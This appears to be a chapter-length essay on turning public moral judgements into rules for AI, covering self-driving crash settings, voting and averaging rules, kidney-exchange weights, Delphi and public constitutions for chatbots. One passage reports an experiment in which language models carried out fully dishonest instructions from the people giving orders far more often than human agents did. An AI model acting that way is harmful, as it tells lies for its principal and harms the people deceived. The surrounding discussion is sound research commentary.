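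| Weight on the passenger | If the car swerves | If it stays on course | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Stay on course |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | Stay on course |

In the second case, an impartial car would have swerved, because a 50% chance of one death is better than a 70% chance. In the third, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this. They want legislation or the courts to limit how selfish a setting can be, would hold manufacturers liable for offering illegal settings, and expect insurers to charge owners more for selfish settings. A higher premium would make these owners pay for some of the risk that their settings shift to other people.

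Letting owners choose their cars' settings puts them all in the game shown in that table. Gogoll and Müller use this to argue for a mandatory setting, as Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that people who start with a moral setting will see selfish owners taking advantage of them and will eventually switch. In the only stable result, nobody is willing to be sacrificed and more people die. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require all cars to use one setting that minimises harm to everyone affected. Bracanović also cites a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice even a child to save themselves, so selfish owners may not be rare.

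Bracanović rejects both proposals, arguing that a selfish setting lets owners treat other people as mere tools for their own survival. A mandatory setting lets the state treat whoever is in the smaller group the same way, and it takes a moral decision away from the individual. It might also frighten people, just as patients would avoid hospitals if doctors were allowed to kill one healthy visitor to save five others. Bonnefon's sixth survey provides some evidence of that fear, but the Korean experiment provides very little. Bracanović would have cars with no rule for choosing between lives, but somebody would still have chosen in advance what those cars do, as with cars that always brake in a straight line.

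A government that wants one setting must also decide which one. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, a car can stay on course, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three bystanders. Staying on course minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 against 1.8. A car using an algorithm inspired by the philosopher John Rawls would swerve, because that reduces the greatest risk any one person faces from 90% to 60%. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car stayed on course and a 45% chance if it swerved.

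The choice between an owner-set control and a mandatory setting depends mostly on how many buyers the mandatory one would put off. The invented death rates used earlier illustrate this, even in the worst case for the control, where every owner sets it to egoistic. If 59% of people buy the car under either policy, the control leads to 46.9 deaths per million and the mandatory setting to 46.3. If the mandatory setting cuts adoption to 21%, it leads to 80.9. A cautious government might therefore let owners choose within legal limits while driverless cars are new, and impose a common setting once few people would go back to driving themselves. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* defends another compromise, in which the law mandates only the default settings. Its effect on safety would depend on how many owners changed them.

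These proposals matter less if people stop owning cars. A robotaxi passenger buys a ride, and the fleet company chooses the software for thousands of vehicles at once. In the payoff example, if a company runs a share *m* of all cars and switches them from utilitarian to self-protective, its riders' risk changes by 2*m* − 1. A company with 10% of the cars lowers its riders' risk by 0.8, but one with more than half raises it, because its riders too often meet its other cars as pedestrians. A company that had to pay for every death its cars caused, inside or outside the car, would prefer utilitarian software whatever its size. Fleet companies would still be tempted to sell self-protection, but there would be only a handful of decision-makers instead of millions, and a regulator can supervise a handful.

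We don't yet know whether customers would want to know a fleet's crash rule. In *Predicting adoption of autonomous vehicles with a focus on levels of autonomy* (Hwang and Ji, 2026), 800 Korean consumers chose between shared driverless cars and three kinds of privately owned ones. A similar experiment could include the crash rule as a feature and compare how much owners and riders care about it.

### Giving orders to an AI

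The same gap between public standards and private wishes can appear whenever people tell a machine to act for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them and they just had to set its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest.

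That control is uncomfortably similar to the ethical knob. Participants who turn it towards profit get a lie told for them without having to tell it or even ask for it, and owners who set a car to egoistic would likewise be saved without having to choose a victim. Inflating a die roll is much less serious than killing a pedestrian, so the percentages don't apply to cars. But the experiment suggests that people act more selfishly when they set a vague goal than when they have to make the decision in plain terms. A carmaker that wanted owners to choose responsibly could describe each setting by whom it would kill.

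Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the humans did. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A human assistant who refuses to lie protects other people from the employer's worst requests, and replacing that assistant with an obedient machine removes the protection unless somebody designs the machine to refuse too.

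The veil of ignorance offers one way to decide what to build in. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* takes up a proposal by Gabriel to have people choose the principles that govern an AI before they know how those principles will affect them. People would choose a principle rather than judge thousands of separate cases, and the public can examine a principle more easily than a large set of recorded choices. Someone who doesn't know whether they will give the orders or be affected by them has a reason to want an assistant that sometimes refuses.

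## Turning many people's answers into one rule

A government that surveys the public about crashes will collect millions of answers that contradict each other. It then needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Different reasonable rules can produce different decisions from the same answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows this with 23 voters who rank three options, which could be three manoeuvres open to a car.

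| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

*Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. *Instant runoff* drops the option with the fewest first places, which is C. Four of C's six voters then move to A, and A beats B 12 to 11. *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Because these preferences form a cycle, the rule discards the one with the narrowest majority (A over B), and B wins.

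Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that better design cannot fully remove this kind of difficulty. Suppose we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking. The group ranking should put A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B, and the order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always decides. *Social choice theory*, the field that grew out of this result, studies which of the requirements to relax.

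### One model per voter, then one for everybody

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* describes a method that seems to avoid having to pick a voting rule. It has four steps:

1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The team used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, about 14 each.
2. Estimate a preference vector for each voter, with one weight for each of 23 features. These are the numbers of 20 types of character, the total number of characters, whether they are in the car, and whether they are crossing legally.
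3. Average the 1.3 million vectors into one.
4. When a crash is unavoidable, use the averaged vector to work out how society would vote on the manoeuvres available, and choose the winner. The team reserves this step for cases that neither engineering nor the law has resolved.

The averaging takes place in advance because a car with a split second left has no time to consult 1.3 million models.

The model of each voter is a formula for the probability that they prefer outcome *x* to outcome *z*:

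P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

Here *x* and *z* are lists of features, such as how many girls survive, and *β* is the voter's list of weights. Each outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features, so *β* · (*x* − *z*) is the voter's score for *x* minus their score for *z*. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts this difference into the probability that the voter chooses *x*. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives about 69%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. The model therefore allows for people who change their minds on close calls, as participants in the kidney studies did. For each voter, the software searches for the weights that make their recorded choices most probable.

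### Why the voting rules agree

For the last step, the paper's Theorem 4.1 proves that, within a single model of this kind, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never penalise an option for moving up in people's rankings. Borda count and many other common rules meet these conditions. The car can therefore skip the vote, calculate one score for each manoeuvre, and pick the manoeuvre that scores highest.

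This works because a single model generates all the votes, as if they came from copies of one person whose judgement varies slightly each time. If A has a higher score than B, any ranking that puts A above B is at least as common among these votes as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A cycle like the one among the 23 voters therefore cannot arise, and the voting rules all give the same result. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* extends this finding to more voting rules and to other kinds of randomness in people's judgements.

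Giving each manoeuvre a single score also keeps the car's choices consistent. Suppose half the voters rank five manoeuvres in the order *x, u, v, y, w* and the other half in the order *y, w, x, u, v*. For each pair of opposing voters, Borda count gives *x* six points and *y* five, so *x* wins. If *u* and *v* are blocked, *y* gets three points and *x* gets two, so the car would switch to *y* because it had lost two options it was not going to use. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that such a switch can't happen with their averaged model under Borda count.

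### Two adults, one child and three voters

However, the theorem applies to the averaged model, not to the people whose vectors were averaged. An invented example with two features, lives saved and children saved, shows the difference. A car can save either two adults, (2, 0), or one child, (1, 1). Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (1, −1), so choosing the adults saves one more life but one fewer child.

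| | Weight on lives | Weight on children | Adults' score minus child's | Chance of choosing the adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 84.1% |
| Second voter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 69.1% |
| Third voter | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2.3% |
| Averaged vector | 0.67 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 43.4% |

Two of the three voters favour the adults, and the mean of the three probabilities for saving the adults is 51.9%. But the averaged vector gives the adults only 43.4%, so the car saves the child. By the theorem, every voting rule it covers would produce the same result, because each would count the votes of an imaginary electorate built from the last row of the table.

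The third voter prevails because their weights are larger. If that voter's vector were (0, 1) instead of (0, 2), the mean probability and the averaged vector would both favour the adults, at about 56% and 57% respectively. If it were (0, 20), the mean probability would still favour the adults, at 51.1%, since no voter can be more than 100% sure of saving the child. But using the averaged vector would save the child almost every time, because weights have no upper limit.

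Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the vectors is a substitute for what they wanted, a single model whose votes would match the mean of all the voters' own choices. There seemed to be no straightforward way to calculate that model. Averaging also assumes that one person's weight of 2 means the same as another's, an assumption ordinary voting does not need. This assumption lets the method avoid Arrow's theorem, which deals with rankings that contain no such numbers.

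The assumption is hard to defend with 14 answers per voter. A model with 23 weights can usually fit all 14 answers perfectly. When it can, doubling every weight makes those answers even more probable, so the data put no upper limit on the size of the weights. That voter's influence on the average then depends on how the software limits the search. Even with more data, large weights would partly measure how consistently a voter answers rather than how much they care.

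Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often the averaged vector gives a different result from a vote, using 3,000 dilemmas. With two options, its choice matched the winner of a sampled vote of the individual models in 98.2% of cases, and with ten options in 95.1%. Reversals like the one in the table therefore seem to be rare. But the votes came from the fitted models rather than from people, so the test shows only that the averaging introduces little error. The team says it could not check the individual models in the same way, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on a new dilemma.

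The simulations give less reason to trust those models. With 20 invented voters and 20 features, a vote based on the estimated vectors picked the right option out of five 74.6% of the time after 30 answers per voter, and 88.2% after 100. The Moral Machine had 23 features and fewer than 15 answers per voter. Its huge number of voters helps because random errors in individual vectors tend to cancel out, but errors that many voters share do not. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a later method that uses everybody's answers to help estimate each person's vector and predicts Moral Machine choices more accurately.

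### Fitting one model to everybody at once

A designer could also skip the individual vectors and fit a single model to all the answers. Companies do something like this when they train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training amounts to an unannounced election. If each response can have its own score, the standard method ranks responses as Borda count would, which favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. If the company first reduces each comparison to the majority's choice, the training ranks responses by how many others they beat.

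In practice, the scores have to come from a limited set of features, which can make the result much worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a single linear model can rank one response above another even when everybody prefers the other. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few weights, so it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit the rest better. Averaging individual vectors avoids this problem, because if every voter's vector gives *x* a higher score than *z*, the average does too.

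Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicate options. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a group choosing a restaurant by counting first choices. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, each gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and a car's software might consider dozens of swerves that differ by a few centimetres. The software that draws up the list therefore has some unintended influence over the result.

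### What a minority gets

In the example with the child, one voter overruled two. When all vectors have the same length, averaging has the opposite problem and gives minorities less than their share. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a population split into a majority and a minority, where everyone in a group has the same preference vector. Each vector has length 1, so only its direction matters. The angle between the two groups' vectors measures how much they disagree. At 0° they agree about every dilemma, at 90° they disagree about half, and at 180° they disagree about all of them.

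The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the averaged one, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If a minority of 30% has an arrow at a right angle to the majority's, the averaged arrow extends 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's, which puts it 23.2° from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 23.2 ÷ 90, or 25.8%, of the disputes.

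| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the 30% minority wins | All dilemmas decided against the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 16.7% | 29.6% | 11.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 25.8% | 37.1% |
| 150° | 83.3% | 12.5% | 72.9% |

Averaging gives the minority almost exactly its 30% when the two groups nearly agree. It protects the minority least when the groups are far apart and the minority has the most to lose, because the two arrows then largely cancel out and most of what remains points the majority's way.

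Whether these numbers are unfair depends on the standard used. If people voted separately on each dilemma, the 70% majority would win every dispute, so averaging gives minorities more influence than ordinary majority rule does. It falls short only by a standard of proportional influence, which Feffer and colleagues favour but few legislatures apply to individual laws. The percentages also assume that dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, whereas real crashes are not. If most crashes involved the feature the groups disagree about, the minority's share could be quite different.

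### When people exaggerate

Averaging people's answers rewards exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. Honest answers would average 5, but the third person can lower the average to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves, by answering 0.

Feffer and colleagues work out what two groups would do if both reasoned this way about preference vectors. In the earlier example, the minority is 30% of people and its vector is 30° from the majority's. If the majority is honest, the minority does best by claiming to be about 115° away, which moves the averaged vector to 25.4° from the majority's. The minority then wins 25.4 ÷ 30, or about 85%, of the disputes. Honest answers would have won it 29.6%, which is already close to its 30% share of people.

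The majority can misreport its preferences too. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the averaged arrow exactly where the majority wants it. In the example, the majority shifts its report 25.4° to the other side, and the minority reports a vector at 90° to the majority's real one. Neither group can do better by changing its report, which makes this an *equilibrium*. Although both groups misreport, the car follows the majority's real preferences in every dispute.

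With a 30% minority, this kind of equilibrium exists as long as the groups are less than 154.6° apart. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its answer, so the answers keep changing and the rule a government got would depend on when it closed the survey.

Few people are likely to go to this trouble. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the groups need not coordinate if each person knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. But one voter among 1.3 million has almost no effect on the average, and working out the best lie takes some trigonometry. An organised campaign is more plausible, especially online, where a few people can vote many times under different names. Moral Machine visitors could see how their choices compared with everyone else's and then play again, which is most of what a campaign would need. They had little reason to run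 one because no car was going to use their answers, but they would have a reason once a government announced that it would follow the results.

### Medians, random draws and vetoes

A possible remedy is to take the median of the chatbot ratings instead of the average. The median of 3, 6 and 6 is 6, and it is still 6 if the person who gave the 3 answers 0 instead. With a single rating scale, lying never helps someone who only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own view.

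A designer could combine preference vectors by taking the median weight for each feature separately. In the example with two adults and a child, this gives (1, 0.5), which saves the adults, as most of the voters wanted. But if 70% of people share one vector, the medians will equal that vector, so the minority loses every dispute even when everybody reports their preferences honestly.

Medians can also produce a rule that nobody holds. Suppose one voter cares only about how many people are saved, another only about children and another only about who is obeying the law, so their weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median weight for each feature is zero. A car using these medians would rate any two outcomes as equal, even if one saved more people, more children and more law-abiding pedestrians, and all three voters preferred it.

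Another option is *random dictatorship*, in which the car follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. The table compares this with the other rules for a 30% minority whose preferences are at 90° to the majority's.

| Rule | Disputes the minority wins if everybody is honest | If both groups report strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the vectors | 25.8% | 0% |
| Median of each weight | 0% | 0% |
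| Random dictatorship | 30% on average | 30% on average |

Random dictatorship gives a minority influence in exact proportion to its size. It also gives nobody a reason to lie, since a person's answer matters only if that person is drawn. Feffer and colleagues still hesitate to recommend it, because economists have long objected that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person drawn.

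The strength of the objection depends on when the draw takes place. If it happens once for a whole country, there is a 70% chance that the minority never wins a dispute. If it happens at every crash, the minority wins about 30% of disputes over time, but two identical crashes on the same day could kill different people, which a court would have trouble explaining to the families. The draw could also select someone with appalling preferences, so a government would have to rule out some outcomes beforehand.

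Another kind of lottery chooses among the options instead of among the voters. Halpern and colleagues describe the *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities that no other set can beat on average in a head-to-head majority vote. For the 23 voters at the start, it selects A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. This is a principled way to deal with a cycle, but when there are only two options, the majority's favourite always wins and the minority's has no chance.

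In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues protect minorities by letting them block options. Each person ranks the options and says which ones they find acceptable. Under one of the team's rules, a group can block an option if all of its members find it unacceptable and rank it low enough, and larger groups can block more options.

Suppose the public considers ten draft crash rules, and a 30% minority ranks them in exactly the opposite order from the 70% majority. The minority can block a draft if it prefers more than 70% of the list to that draft, so it can block its bottom two. The majority can block a draft if it prefers more than 30% of the list to that draft, so it can block its bottom six. The minority's bottom two are the majority's top two, so if each group finds everything it can block unacceptable, only the majority's third and fourth choices are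 left.

Blocking suits crash rules better than lotteries because it leads to one published rule that treats similar cases the same way. However, it does not choose among the surviving drafts, and Dong and colleagues leave that choice to a later stage. It also gives power to whoever writes the list of drafts. If an official added five slightly reworded copies of the majority's favourite, the minority could no longer block them all.

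### Choices that no formula makes

All these rules need decisions that come before any mathematics. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three:

- *Standing* is about whose views count.
- *Measurement* is about how to find out what those views are.
- *Aggregation* is about how to combine them.

Baum illustrates standing with the speed of driverless cars. Passengers benefit from a faster car, but nearly everyone else benefits from a slower one because it uses less energy and pollutes less. One study found that the way a car is programmed to drive changes its energy use per mile by 13%. When a car learns its driving style from its passengers, everyone else has no say, even if no one intended to exclude them. Surveys that ask whether to spare the young over the old mostly count adults' answers, although about a quarter of the world's people are under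 15. Future generations will live with the pollution but cannot answer surveys at all.

The rule a car follows depends partly on how the survey questions are worded. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, almost all of them wanted cars to ignore sex, so a designer who averages forced choices will build a different car from one who averages policy answers, even if both use the same formula. The method of combining answers also matters. Depending on which of the rules above is used, the same answers lead to saving either the adults or the child, and a minority wins anywhere from none to 30% of the disputes.

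Designers cannot hand these decisions over to the public or to a clever AI. A vote on who should vote first needs a list of voters. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote by men. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, accepts that social choice seems unable to settle the deeper questions of standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views just moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see.

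Somebody could also use these decisions to rig the result. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers how people could change the values an AI will adopt by changing whose views count, how the system measures those views or how it combines them. At the extreme, they could alter the population itself, for instance through fertility policy. A company that draws up the list of voters can get the answer it wants even if every voter is honest, whereas Feffer's groups could only lie about their preferences.

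Baum concludes that designers should worry less about whether to use social choice and more about these decisions, which they also face if they write the ethics themselves. Conitzer and colleagues are much more hopeful about the field, but they ask nearly the same questions about who should give feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Their main proposal for language models is to make the method of combining feedback explicit. Several people would rank the possible responses to the same prompt, and a voting rule chosen for the purpose would combine their rankings before training begins. The choice of rule still wouldn't be neutral, but outsiders could at least see it and object.

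The choice also depends on why the designer asked the public. Baum distinguishes a *procedural* reason, that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, from a *wise-crowd* reason, that many people together judge better than a few. The procedural reason favours rules that protect minorities and reward honesty, which is a problem for averaging. The wise-crowd reason favours averaging, because one person's odd mistakes tend to have little effect on the average of a million answers. But a designer who relies on this reason needs an independent standard for better judgement, because the crowd's own view can't be used to test whether the crowd is right.

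## Where public answers have been used and where the law limits them

People who match donated kidneys to patients already use numbers much like those a crash program would need. In a *kidney exchange*, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. An algorithm picks the swaps, and in the United States a committee sets the weights that determine which transplants it favours. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried taking the weights from the public instead.

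### Breaking ties between kidney patients

The team first asked 100 online workers which features of a patient a kidney allocation policy should or should not consider. Age was the most popular, with 80 answers for and ten against, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came next (53 to five), followed by general health (44 to nine). The team used these three features to invent eight patients, then asked another 289 workers who should get the kidney in every possible pair.

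| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | About 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
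| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores in the last column come from the *Bradley-Terry model*. Under this model, a respondent choosing between two patients with scores *p* and *q* will choose the first with probability *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

The algorithm uses these scores only to break ties, the third of the four uses of public answers. It first finds the largest number of transplants the pool allows, considering only medical compatibility. If several sets of swaps reach that number, it picks the set with the highest total score. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. Only one of the two type B patients can swap with the first, so the algorithm picks the one with the higher score.

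In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients of every kind. The new one matched about the same share overall, but it matched the highest-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Nearly all the patients who gained or lost were hard to match because they had type O blood or a donor with type AB. Using the public's answers just to break ties made a large difference to these patients' chances.

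### Why 0.9 does not mean nine times the value

If 90% of respondents would choose one patient over another, the first patient's score must be nine times the second's (0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9), even if nobody thinks saving the first is nine times as important. The respondents may all think the two are nearly equal and lean the same way when they have to choose, as most of Bigman and Gray's respondents did with men and women.

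Freedman and colleagues raise this objection themselves about the top two patients in the table. The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, but this does not mean that saving the first is more than four times as important. If an algorithm used the scores to compare different numbers of patients, it would leave four patients of the second kind without a kidney to save one of the first, because the four scores add up to only 4 × 0.236 = 0.944. The team prevented this by always maximising the number of transplants first, because respondents had never compared one patient with several.

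The team also tried weights that kept the patients in the same order but fell in equal steps, from 1 for the top patient to 0.993 for the bottom one. The simulated matches hardly changed, but the size of the weights can still decide an individual tie. Suppose one set of swaps saves the top and bottom patients and another saves two patients of the second-ranked kind. The first set scores higher under the original weights, by 1.003 to 0.472, but the second scores higher under the equal steps, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases must be rare in the simulations or cancel out.

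No exchange should adopt these particular weights, and the team says so. The workers may not have been representative, and nobody told them how dangerous a skin cancer in remission is. Doctors, patients and donors had no part in the process. Later kidney studies found that people often change their answers when the choice is close, which makes the weights even less certain.

The workers also disagreed with each other, which a single list of scores doesn't show. With one list, the algorithm always ranks the top patient above an otherwise identical patient with a history of heavy drinking, even though some respondents chose the drinker. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, therefore estimated how preferences vary across the population and drew a new set of weights at random for each donor–patient pair that joined the pool. This method matched just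 as many patients, and it is close to the random dictatorship that Feffer and colleagues considered.

Freedman reports that the algorithm using randomly drawn rankings also satisfied preferences better, because the patients it matched stood higher in those rankings on average. That isn't very surprising, since no other algorithm used the rankings to choose patients. The result shows that a program can reflect disagreement without reducing the number of transplants. We can't learn from the simulation whether patients would accept a random draw of values.

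### Delphi

Delphi relied on the crowd much more heavily. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained this language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements by American crowd workers and put it online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and got a verdict, such as that it was wrong or fine. No expert or official mediated between the crowd's judgements and the verdicts, so public judgement was the source of the rule, the strongest of the four uses.

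Delphi did well on most everyday situations, but visitors soon found appalling answers. It rated genocide as acceptable if that would make everybody happy, and rated some groups of people as more morally acceptable than others by race and sexual orientation. The crowd workers had presumably not endorsed genocide. More likely, the model had learned to associate phrases about making people happy with approval, and applied this to a case unlike any the workers had judged. A carmaker would face the same risk with a model trained on millions of ordinary crashes, because nobody would have checked its answers for unusual ones.

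The biases are a different sort of failure. Crowd workers have prejudices, and the texts that language models learn from contain them too, so a model trained better on the same material might reproduce them more faithfully.

In a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States, and concede that it has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They now favour a hybrid, in which explicit moral principles constrain what a model learns from people's verdicts. Freedman and colleagues had reached a similar view about allocating kidneys. Their algorithm could not learn racial discrimination directly, because respondents were never told a patient's race, but the researchers warn that subtler biases could remain.

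### Rules for a chatbot from a thousand Americans

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). So far, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have used public answers much more selectively.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with *Constitutional AI*, a method in which one model compares pairs of possible responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The list of principles is the constitution, and Anthropic's employees wrote the original. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked the public to write another. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

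1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They all had to have some familiarity with generative AI, because people in the pilots who lacked it often submitted nonsense.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive entries.
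3. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. It then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it.
4. The team kept the highest-scoring statements, which meant a cut-off of 0.723, merged similar ones, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses.

Multiplying the two groups' levels of support gives the smaller group nearly a veto. Suppose one group has 70% of participants and the other has 30%, and 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement. The statement has 84.5% support overall, but it fails because its score is only 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

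The team set the cut-off without regard to public opinion. They wanted the public's constitution to contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because a list of a very different length might have disrupted the training.

Anthropic's post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives examples of statements that failed. Few people agreed that an AI should be an ordained minister or that it should not give advice. The two groups split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, or personal liberty above collective welfare, so the constitution included neither statement. This split closely resembles the choice between a utilitarian vehicle and a self-protective one. A method that keeps only what both groups accept can produce a good list of shared rules, but it leaves out the trade-offs on which a designer most needs guidance.

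About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. The team then trained two small models, identical except for their constitutions, and compared them.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
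|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias on nine dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher, and closer to liberals than conservatives |

In the bottom row, the model that followed the public's rules gave answers less like the public's. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues think this is because it more often refused to give political opinions, as one would expect when the public asks for impartiality. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people's views on an issue are different from their views on what a machine should say about it. A company that copied Americans' political opinions into a model would be ignoring what these Americans asked for.

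The evidence that public input improved the model is weak. The clearest benefit, the reduction in bias, was small. The team had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models with the same prompts, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

The experimental model's rules came from the public's answers, after a good deal of editing. In its products, Anthropic has used the answers more as information than as a source of rules. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights.

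### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's existing *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices.

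OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, humility and fairness. They disagreed more about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses that a person and the model ranked in the same order, random rankings would score 50%. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences during earlier training, so some of the agreement may come from that rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this and says a different model could interpret the same text differently.

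Researchers and a reasoning model then looked at the disagreements and proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI accepted a change on political content for broad audiences but declined changes on erotica and on political content tailored to particular people. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also lists political content as the main area of change.

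OpenAI says it didn't simply follow the participants because they had judged single responses. They hadn't, for example, weighed erotica against the safety of children or asked what would happen if millions of people used a model for targeted political persuasion. This is a fair reason to hesitate, because a tailored message to one voter may look harmless, as may moving a car slightly closer to one cyclist, and the harm appears only when a machine does it everywhere.

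OpenAI used the public's answers as information, the least demanding of the four uses. People could point to problems in the rules but could not make OpenAI fix them. The company chose the prompts, wrote the responses and decided which proposals to adopt, and it was least willing to change the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy. It never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

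### Public input in the companies' 2026 documents

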